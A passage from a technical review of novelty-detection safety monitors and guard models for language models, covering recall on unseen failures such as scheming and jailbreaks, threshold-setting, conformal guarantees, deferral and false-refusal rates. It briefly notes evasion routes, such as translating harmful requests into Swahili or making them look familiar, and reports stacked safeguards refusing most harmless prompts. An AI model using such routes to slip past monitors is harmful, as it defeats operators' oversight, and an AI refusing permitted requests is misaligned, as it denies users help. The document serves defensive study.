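Feng and colleagues got the best results by taking features from the trained guard at the last token, where the guard classifies the conversation. With these features, the combined monitor caught 38.1% of unseen failures, compared with 32.1% using features from the same place in the original pretrained model. The guard alone caught 31.3%.

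This advantage may come partly from repeating the guard's safety judgement. The monitor measures distance from the average *safe* conversation, and the guard's features separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, so a conversation can score as distant because it resembles a known harm. That helps catch harm, but it means the 38.1% isn't purely a measure of how well the monitor detects novelty.

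### Larger guards and more varied training

Adding both novelty scores to a small guard worked about as well as making the guard 20 times larger. The guard built on Qwen2.5 1.5B caught 21.5% of unseen failures on its own and 29.9% with both scores, while the 32B guard caught 28.5% on its own. In the published averages, which include known harms, the small guard with both scores leads the 32B guard 36.7% to 36.0%.

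However, the two monitors had different strengths. The 32B guard caught 86.3% of controlling behaviour, compared with 74.2% for the small monitor, while the small monitor caught 43.3% of scheming, compared with 24.8% for the 32B guard. Much of the small monitor's lead on scheming did not come from novelty scores, because the small guard alone caught 35.8%. Combining a larger guard with novelty scores also worked well in the Qwen2.5 family, where the 32B guard with both scores reached 37.0%.

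The Gemma guards did not follow the same pattern. Moving from 9B to 27B slightly improved the guard alone, from 31.3% to 32.9%, but reduced the monitor with both scores from 39.2% to 33.3%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model's training settings were poorly chosen. The rule for choosing λ could also be responsible. If even a small weight lowered recall on known harms, the rule would have given the novelty scores almost no weight. That would explain why the 27B monitor's results with both scores are almost identical to those of the guard alone.

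Developers could instead train the guard on more kinds of failure and hope that it generalises to the rest. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a Gemma 2 9B guard on the original data and six of the seven failures, then measuring recall on the seventh, leaving out each failure in turn. Recall averaged 51.8%, well above the original guard's 39.2% with both novelty scores. It rose to 81.6% for scheming, 40.7% for hidden tool use and 30.7% for missing tools. The novelty scores still caught more jailbreaks, 70.0% compared with 61.2%. Both approaches caught less than 2% of the insecure code.

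Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that varied training data can't be relied on alone. Some failures resemble each other, so a guard trained on one kind of tool deception does better on the other kind. To separate that effect from a general benefit of variety, they trained guards on one extra failure at a time and counted a conversation as caught if any of these guards flagged it. A single guard trained on six failures did much better than these guards combined on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same or worse on most other failures.

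This comparison puts varied training at a greater disadvantage than it seems, because each of the separate guards has its own 1% false positive rate. Six of them together could flag up to 6% of ordinary conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. The experiment shows that varied training helps more in some cases than in others. It also suggests that developers who already know of several related failures should train on them before expecting much from a novelty score.

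### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A novelty score also rises for harmless conversations that are unfamiliar, such as those in a new language. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe test conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The figures are again for Gemma 2 9B.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
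|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with the general model's stated uncertainty | 1.1% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The rule for choosing λ makes this problem worse. It increases the weight on novelty until recall on known harms starts to fall, and it ignores false alarms on harmless conversations of a new kind. A developer who included some of those conversations when setting λ would probably choose a smaller weight and catch fewer unseen failures.

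Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the published average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have such a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose the Swahili conversations lie a distance δ from the average, in a direction where ordinary conversations have a standard deviation of σ. If Swahili makes up a small share f of the reference data, the squared distance in that direction becomes approximately

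$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2 + f\delta^2}.$$

If δ is 100σ, the squared distance is 10,000 when the reference data contain no Swahili. It falls to about 1,670 when 20 of the 40,000 reference conversations are in Swahili, because those 20 increase the variance in the direction that separates Swahili from the other conversations.

The remedy requires someone to notice the false alarms, confirm that the conversations are harmless and add examples. Even afterwards, the monitor flagged Swahili conversations more than seven times as often as familiar ones. The added examples may also make harmful Swahili conversations harder to catch. These lie in the same direction as the harmless ones, so they would lose much of their novelty too, and catching them would depend on the guard. MOOD's seven failure sets don't test harmful Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether this happens.

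### A detector that models only safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the safe/unsafe classifier with T3, a method that learns what safe prompts look like and treats any prompt that differs greatly from them as a possible threat. T3 needs no harmful examples, so in principle it can flag new kinds of harm as well as known ones.

T3 turns each prompt into three feature vectors, using three ready-made networks that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares the prompt with a reference collection of safe ones. Around any prompt, one can draw the smallest ball that contains its k nearest neighbours. For each of the three networks, T3 computes four numbers for a new prompt:

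- **precision**: whether the new prompt lies inside the ball of at least one safe prompt
- **density**: how many safe prompts' balls contain it, scaled by k and the size of the collection
- **recall**: the share of safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball
- **coverage**: whether at least one safe prompt does

Recall here is a geometric measure, not the share of harmful inputs caught. Finally, a statistical model fitted to these twelve numbers for safe prompts gives each new prompt an anomaly score.

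The last two numbers depend on the other prompts in the test. The size of a new prompt's ball depends on how close its neighbours are among the *new* prompts. If many similar harmful prompts arrive together, each has a small ball with no safe prompts inside, so it can be detected. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic would have more distant neighbours, and its larger ball would probably contain safe prompts.

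T3 relies heavily on information from the other new prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues used only precision and density, which don't depend on those prompts, the error rate on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The full method's results may therefore overstate how well it would detect a new kind of attack the first time someone tries it.

### What the error rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues describe their main error rate as the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. But the published numbers fit a share of the harmful prompts instead. On OR-Bench, where the test contains 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, one version of T3 has an error rate of 22.17%. That matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. In another test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the rate is 4.35%, which matches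 2 of the 46 harmful prompts.

The rates therefore appear to be the share of *harmful* prompts that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. Work on unseen classes often uses this convention, but it changes the meaning of the paper's main claim. The claimed reduction in false positives, by a factor of up to 40, would be a reduction in missed harmful prompts, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. MOOD's main results use a false alarm rate of 1%.

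The next table follows this reading. It gives the rate for the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine to fit a boundary around the safe data, and the lowest rate for any other method in the study.

| Source of harmful prompts | T3's AUROC | Missed by T3 | Missed by the best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| CivilComments | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
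| AdvBench | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 72.7% |

T3 performed best on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. The safe prompts were mostly instructions and questions for an assistant, so the two groups differ in style and purpose as well as offensiveness. T3 might separate them about as well if the posts were polite. It did much worse on HarmBench and BeaverTails, where more of the harmful inputs look like ordinary requests to an assistant. Image benchmarks that took known and unseen classes from different photograph collections raised the same doubt.

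The comparison with other methods also has weaknesses. Ganguly and colleagues claim a 37-fold improvement over the "best baseline" on OffensEval, but they compare against DuoGuard, a small guard model that missed 75.2%. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter in the same comparison, did better, missing 51.7%. Some of the guard models output only a few fixed scores, so they have no useful threshold. Llama Guard 3 missed 100% of the OffensEval posts when scored by its written label and 70% when scored by the probabilities behind that label.

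T3's results also depend on the feature network. When Ganguly and colleagues tried a larger network with four billion parameters, the share of OffensEval posts that T3 missed rose from 2.0% to 41.1%.

A plain Mahalanobis distance on general text features did especially badly on the direct requests for harm in AdvBench. Its AUROC was 27%, far below chance, so it usually rated harmful requests as more typical than safe ones. Features from a trained guard gave much better results in MOOD. These results suggest that training on the difference between safe and unsafe content can improve the features that novelty detection needs, although Ganguly and colleagues argue that extra training tends to damage them.

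### Does it recognise harm or unfamiliarity?

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works across 14 languages without retraining. On one multilingual collection of toxic prompts, its AUROC was 98.0% in English and ranged from 97.7% in Russian to 98.2% in Portuguese. They interpret this as evidence that T3 detects signs of harm that don't depend on language.

However, the foreign-language prompts in this test were all harmful, so a detector that flagged every Russian prompt would do very well on it. MOOD's monitor with Mahalanobis distance, for example, flagged almost every Swahili conversation. To tell whether T3 detects harm or only a change of language, someone would have to measure how often it flags harmless Russian prompts. The similar result in English doesn't show that T3 detects harm, because those prompts could differ from the safe ones in style.

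T3's results in specialised fields have the same problem. Its AUROC was above 99% on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, but the safe prompts came from general collections, so the test can't show whether T3 would let an ordinary question about sick leave through. For WildGuardMix, another collection, Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled "harmful" *or* "adversarial". If T3 flagged a harmless prompt written in the style of an attack, they therefore counted it as a correct detection, whereas MOOD would count it as a false alarm.

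OR-Bench comes closest to testing harmless but unfamiliar prompts, since its safe prompts are ones that language models tend to refuse by mistake. But Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 for this test on 3,500 of OR-Bench's safe prompts, so we can't tell from the results how T3 would treat harmless but alarming-looking prompts that were missing from its reference data. The better version of T3 still missed 22.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard 3.

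T3's dependence on its reference data was clearest in a test that used the response people preferred from each pair as safe reference data. Many of the preferred responses contained profanity and closely resembled the rejected ones, and no method in the study did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that this approach works only when safe and harmful content occupy different regions of the feature space. They suggest combining T3 with a slower model that can reason about requests near the boundary.

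Someone who writes a harmful input can also make it look familiar. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 harmful prompts worded to resemble innocent ones and reported an AUROC of 98.0%. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, the harmful prompts were all written by one method, and the safe prompts all came from a single collection with its own style.

T3 is fast enough to check a language model's answer every 20 tokens while the model is still writing. In a test with 5,000 prompts, these checks increased the total running time by 6%.

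### Scoring the prompt with its response

In some harmful exchanges, the prompt looks ordinary or its purpose is clear only from the response. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) therefore analyses the prompt and the language model's response together. The method can sort inputs into several classes using synthetic examples instead of collected ones, and it outputs a probability, so the operator can adjust the threshold.

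PROOD outperformed earlier detectors on TrustLLM, OR-Bench and AdvBench, with the largest improvement raising F1 from 87.1% to 93.4%. Reading the response should help with failures such as MOOD's sycophancy and controlling behaviour, where the prompt gives no warning. However, none of these three benchmarks repeats MOOD's experiment of withholding whole kinds of failure from a guard's training. Waiting for a response also means running the language model on requests that a prompt filter might have blocked.

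### Training the guard on what the detector finds

A novelty score can also select examples for retraining. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed such a system with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer service assistant runs on a language model. To show why a fixed guard might not be enough, they first tested Llama Guard, which caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% when each of three kinds of jailbreak altered the wording.

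AdaptiveGuard is a small guard built on GPT-2. It learned to separate 6,905 safe prompts from 12,233 unsafe ones, all shorter than 100 characters. During training, Yang and colleagues also used an energy score, which combines all of the guard's logits:

$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k/T}.$$

T is a temperature setting. With T = 1, the energy is close to the highest logit with its sign reversed, so familiar inputs should have low energy. The logits (8, 2, 1) and (3, −3, −4), which no MSP threshold could separate, have energies of about −8 and −3. An additional training loss pushes the energy of known prompts below one limit, m_in, and that of sample outliers above another, m_out:

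$$L = \text{average}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \text{average}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big],$$

where x stands for known prompts and x′ for outliers. The outliers were 17,176 jailbreak prompts. So although AdaptiveGuard may not have trained on the particular jailbreaks in its test, it had trained on the general category. MOOD allowed its detectors no such examples.

Once deployed, AdaptiveGuard detects novelty with Mahalanobis distance, which worked better in tests than the energy score. Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. At the best of three thresholds, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. That works out to about 33 ordinary prompts flagged, or 3.5% of them. The jailbreaks differed greatly in form from the short, plain prompts in the training data,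 so this was an easier task than recognising a new kind of harm in ordinary wording.

Each detected prompt then triggers a small update to the guard. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new type of jailbreak, compared with four for Llama Guard updated in the same way. The hardest type took AdaptiveGuard 38 updates. It also kept its performance on the original kinds of prompt, with a median F1 of 85% after the updates, compared with 80% for the larger version of Llama Guard.

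Yang and colleagues ran these updates only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified. A live detector would also flag harmless prompts that are merely unfamiliar, such as a customer's first question in Welsh. If the guard were trained on that question as an attack, it would learn to block harmless requests in Welsh. The 20 Swahili conversations helped MOOD's monitor because the researchers knew that they were safe. In a deployed system, somebody has to judge whether a flagged prompt is safe before the guard learns from it.

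## Where should the threshold be set, and what should happen to a flagged request?

An operator should lower the threshold for flagging only while the extra flags prevent more harm than the extra wrong refusals cause. When harmful requests are rare, most flags are wrong even at a low false positive rate, so it is usually better to check a flagged request further than to refuse it.

### The cost rule

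Suppose that refusing an acceptable request costs C_R and serving a bad one, a miss, costs C_M. If a request is bad with probability p, serving it has an expected cost of p·C_M, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_R. Refusing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_M}.$$

Elkan derives the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If answering a bad request does 99 times as much harm as refusing a good one, the operator should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being bad. Elkan notes that a bank can likewise be right to decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

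The probability p depends on how common bad requests are. If they make up a share π of the traffic, Bayes' rule turns the condition on p into a condition on the filter's score s:

$$\frac{P(s\mid \text{bad})}{P(s\mid \text{acceptable})} > \frac{C_R}{C_M}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With the same costs, the score must be about ten times as common among bad requests as among acceptable ones when π is 0.1%, but only more common when π is 1%.

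An operator therefore needs to correct a guard model's probability before comparing it with the 1% threshold. Suppose half of the guard's training examples were unsafe, and it gives a request a 90% chance of being unsafe. If only 0.1% of real requests are unsafe, the corrected chance is about 0.9%. Elkan's correction assumes that bad requests still look like the bad examples in training, which is false for a new kind of harm.

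Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to unseen classes. Let r(x) be the expected loss from labelling x as a known class, g(x) the density of unseen inputs at x divided by that of known ones, and u the share of inputs that are unseen. The best classifier rejects x when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{u}{1-u}\,g(x) > \varepsilon_1,$$

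where ε₁ is the cost of rejecting a known input, ε₂ of accepting an unseen one and ε₃ of rejecting an unseen one. With u = 0, this is Chow's rule.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) reach a rule of the same form and prove that a fixed MSP threshold can fail completely. If an input fits two known classes equally well, its MSP is 0.5 whether it has a 1% or a 99% chance of belonging to an unseen class.

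Some unseen requests to a filter are harmless. If a share h of unseen requests is harmful, the average value of ε₂ − ε₃ is h·C_M − (1 − h)·C_R. This is positive only when h is above C_R/(C_R + C_M), the same threshold as before. If C_M is 99 times C_R, novelty by itself justifies a refusal only when more than 1% of unseen requests are harmful.

Operators may find it hard to put a number on how bad each kind of error is. Franc and colleagues suggest limiting error rates instead, for example by requiring the filter to accept at least 99% of known inputs and then minimising the other errors.

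### One million requests

The following example is illustrative. Of one million requests, 1,000 are harmful in ways that the filter's training data did not cover. The filter has a recall of 45.7% and a false positive rate of 1%, the published figures for Feng and colleagues' monitor with both novelty scores. It catches 457 harmful requests and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones, so the share of flags that are right is

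$$\frac{457}{457+9{,}990} \approx 4.4\%.$$

Suppose now that 5% of the acceptable requests are novel but benign, and that the filter flags 97.8% of them, the rate at which the monitor flagged harmless Swahili conversations. The number of acceptable requests flagged rises to about 58,300, and only 0.8% of flags are correct. The 45.7% figure also includes known harms. Using the 39.2% average for unseen failures alone, the share of correct flags would be 3.8% in the earlier case and 0.7% in this one.

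Refusing every flagged request is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a wrong refusal, or 128 times as bad when benign novel requests are included. These ratios are averages, but an operator choosing a threshold needs to know how many correct and wrong refusals each further loosening would add. The next table applies the monitor's published recall at three false positive rates to the same million requests, excluding the benign novel ones.

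| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Acceptable requests flagged | Extra wrong flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 355 | 4,995 | 14 |
| 1% | 457 | 9,990 | 49 |
| 2% | 502 | 19,980 | 222 |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, it is worth moving from 0.5% to 1% but not from 1% to 2%. Judging by the average at 2%, which is only 40 wrong flags per catch, would make the second move look worthwhile too.

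The same filter would look far better on a test with more harmful examples. If 8% of the examples were harmful, about 80% of its flags would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour, uses that rate. It counts a monitor as useful only if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. No model in the study met both conditions.

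*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, reports that if 2% of citations were invented, only about 16% of the best independently developed tool's flags would be correct. Changing this base rate hardly affected the tools' ranking. An operator can therefore compare filters on a test set with many bad examples, but has to recalculate the share of correct flags for real traffic.

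### Why yesterday's threshold drifts

Operators often choose a threshold by scoring a sample of recent acceptable requests and finding the value that flags 1% of them. With the threshold fixed, the false positive rate can rise as traffic changes. If harmless Swahili requests grow from none to 2% of acceptable traffic, the filter in the example flags 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 97.8%, or about 2.9%, of acceptable requests, nearly three times the original rate.

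Hendrickx and colleagues point out that nobody can fix the rejection rate in advance when the data keep changing, and they suggest a threshold that adapts. But if an attack raises harmful requests to 3% of traffic, an adaptive threshold that always flags the most unusual 1% of requests can catch at most a third of them.

*UniGuard* (2026) tests how well a confidence threshold carries over to new data. It sets thresholds at which a guard would decide at least 80% of the development examples itself and defer the rest to a person or a stronger model. On three other benchmarks, a guard trained for good calibration still decided about three quarters of the cases, while a version without that training decided about two fifths. With the second guard, an operator who had planned to review at most 20% of cases would have had to review about 60%.

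### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new input with n ordinary ones that were not used to train the detector. In terms of requests, the p-value of x is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of the } n \text{ requests at least as unusual as } x}{n+1},$$

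and the filter flags x when u(x) is at most 1%. With 999 ordinary requests for comparison, it flags x if no more than nine of them are as unusual. If x comes from the same distribution as the other 999, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. This works for any score, however poor.

That generality is also a limitation, because the guarantee does not cover recall. A filter that scored requests at random would satisfy it while catching only 1% of the harmful ones.

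The 1% is also an average over possible comparison samples. Bates and colleagues show that a particular sample of 1,600 can still give a false positive rate above 1.5%, and the chance of this is about 3% by their formula. They offer a stricter version that holds for, say, 90% of samples, but it flags fewer inputs.

A 1% false positive rate does not limit the share of flags that are wrong, as the example of a million requests showed. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction for multiple tests can limit that share on average. But they count a flag as correct whenever the input comes from outside the original distribution, so a filter could flag every harmless Swahili request and still meet this guarantee.

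All of these guarantees require new acceptable requests to come from the same distribution as the comparison sample. The usual technical condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Changes in users' behaviour are a concern, and so are changes to the model's settings after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees survive when those settings change.

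Without such changes, the methods mostly keep false alarms within the stated limits. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on answers to maths problems, and all but one stayed within them.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied business data from a period disrupted by COVID-19. A method that adapts to recent errors restored the target error rate on average, but its predictions became much less informative. Two standard tests for a change in the data raised an alarm on every task, including those where the conformal method still worked well. After such an alarm, an operator still has to label some recent requests to find out whether the threshold has failed.

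### Choosing a response

Each possible response to a flag has its own costs, so each can have its own threshold.

| Response | Effect on an acceptable request | Effect on a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no help | Stops it |
| Ask the user to clarify | One more message | Stops it only if the reply reveals the purpose |
| Pass to a stronger filter or model | A short delay | Stops it if the stronger system recognises the harm |
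| Send to human review | A long delay | Stops it if the reviewer recognises the harm |
| Serve and log for retraining | No delay, but less privacy | Lets it through, but may help catch later ones |

Asking for clarification suits requests with unusual wording, such as the one from the bank customer whose card is stuck in a machine. It is a weak defence against deliberate misuse, because the user can invent a harmless purpose.

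Human review can quickly become impractical. If each review takes a minute, the 10,447 flags in the first version of the example would take 174 hours. The 58,800 in the second would take 980, which is over two hours for each harmful request found.

A second filter can clear most of the wrongly flagged requests before the operator refuses any. Suppose, again for illustration, that it stops 80% of the harmful requests that the first filter flags and 2% of the acceptable ones it flags. In the version with benign novelty, the two filters together stop 366 harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 1,170 acceptable ones. Refusing every flagged request would wrongly refuse 58,300. The 80% may be optimistic, because the second filter might not have been trained on the new harm either.

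Logging doesn't prevent the first instance of a harm, but it provides examples for correcting the filter. After receiving 20 Swahili examples, Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor had a 7.6% flag rate and 44.8% recall. At those rates, about 3.3% of the flags in the example would be right instead of 0.8%.

### Deferring to a stronger guard

Most research on passing requests between guards uses uncertainty, not novelty, to choose which requests to pass. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 guard models on ten benchmarks. The models' calibration errors ranged from 6% to 28%, and correcting the scores afterwards brought most below 2.5%. When a guard with two billion parameters passed its uncertain cases to one with eight billion, the pair came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues,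 2025) also chooses between a small and a large guard, since small ones often do worse on hard examples.

These savings are little evidence that deferral works on new harms, because a guard that is confidently wrong never defers. On benchmarks held out from their own guard's training, Lek and colleagues measured a calibration error of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 9.5% for Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 4's log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was more than three times Llama Guard 3's. Llama Guard 4 therefore probably made more mistakes with near-total confidence, which deferral based on uncertainty would miss.

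*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2026) gives an example of this failure. A small classifier separated high-stakes from low-stakes conversations, and the system could send some of them to a larger expert model. The classifier confidently labelled a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes. The expert would have corrected this, but the classifier was less certain about 99 of the 128 conversations in the batch, so the system didn't send this one. It did send a medical scan report that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the expert labelled it incorrectly.

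Pona and colleagues instead train a second small classifier to predict how much the expert would improve each answer:

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x) - P_{\text{classifier}}(y\mid x),$$

where y is the correct label. With expert calls limited to 35% of conversations, this raised accuracy by 2.8 points over deferring the most uncertain ones. The method can guarantee a limit on either expert calls or errors, but only for conversations from the same distribution as the calibration data. The second classifier also learns from labelled examples, so it has no obvious way to predict the expert's value on an unfamiliar harm.

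The method used to correct confidence scores also affects deferral. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, with isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps. Isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to five, leaving few thresholds to choose from, while Platt scaling kept them all. Neither method can fix confidence scores that carry no information. One model answered 89.2% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 50.9%, where chance is 50%.

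Another arrangement sends a request to a second guard only if the first filter flags it. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) can work this way. A small classifier reads the language model's internal activations, and a separate reasoning guard checks the requests it flags. This can correct wrong refusals but can't catch requests the classifier missed. A novelty score is more useful earlier, where it can send a request to the stronger guard even when the first guard rates it safe with high confidence.

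### How often filters refuse harmless requests

False refusal rates vary greatly from test to test. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of ordinary instructions and 2.2% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-looking prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a false refusal rate of 35% for a guard with eight billion parameters on its OR-Bench sample. The two studies may have used different guards and prompts. The second also counts refusals by the language model that the guard protects, because the user gets no answer either way.

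Combining safeguards can greatly increase refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless prompts written to match harmful ones, the protected model refused 8% with no safeguards, 26% with the guard, and 83% with the full stack of safeguards. Removing the guard from the stack reduced refusals only to 82%, although the six remaining safeguards, tested one at a time, had refused 56% of the prompts between them. Using the safeguards together must therefore have caused additional refusals, so an operator can't work out the total from separate tests.

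Testing only on ordinary prompts can also hide wrongful refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about science, maths and programming. However, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Guards also differ in which error they make more often. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

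*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) attributes many false refusals to filters that judge only the request. A language model can often respond safely to a risky request by adding a warning or refusing. Li and Zhan's filter uses the model's internal activations to try to predict whether the response will be harmful. They report far fewer false refusals with similar detection of harm. However, the filter learns from responses labelled harmful, so it could still miss a new kind of harm.

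### Who gets refused

The overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a few users. In the example with benign novelty, 84% of the wrong flags fall on the 5% of acceptable requests that are unfamiliar. A Swahili speaker who sends ten harmless requests can expect nearly all of them to be flagged, while a typical user can expect one flag per hundred requests. Rephrasing won't help if the filter is reacting to the language, and the operator may have no reviewer who reads Swahili.

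An operator could set a separate threshold for each language so that the filter flags 1% of acceptable requests in each. The conformal method needs at least 99 acceptable requests per language, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 1%. However, harmful requests in Swahili would also need a higher novelty score to be flagged, and attackers could exploit this by translating their requests into Swahili.

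Turning off the novelty score for Swahili might not be fair either. If the guard alone doesn't recognise harmful requests in Swahili, Swahili speakers would get fewer false refusals but less protection.

### What to measure before relying on the trigger

The operator should measure recall separately for each type of harm left out of the filter's training, because the average can be high even if the filter almost never catches one type. Operators who use a vendor's filter usually can't control its training data, but they can write test cases for harms specific to their own service, such as misuse of a newly launched product.

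Reviewing ordinary traffic is a poor substitute for such tests. In the first version of the example, the filter misses 543 harmful requests among the roughly 990,000 it doesn't flag. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of these unflagged requests at random would usually find at most one harmful request, far too few to estimate recall.

Operators need to test separately for false refusals, using harmless but unfamiliar requests, such as those that are in a new language, concern a newly launched product, use specialist vocabulary or ask about an alarming subject. If the filter flags none of 300 harmless Swahili requests, the operator can be about 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 1% of similar requests. If the test had only 20 requests and none were flagged, a rate as high as about 14% would still be plausible.

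The operator should run both kinds of test on the complete system at the threshold it will use, and repeat them whenever the filter, the language model or the user population changes. Before the filter starts refusing requests, a trial in which it only logs flags will also show how many flags reviewers would face each day and how many are correct.
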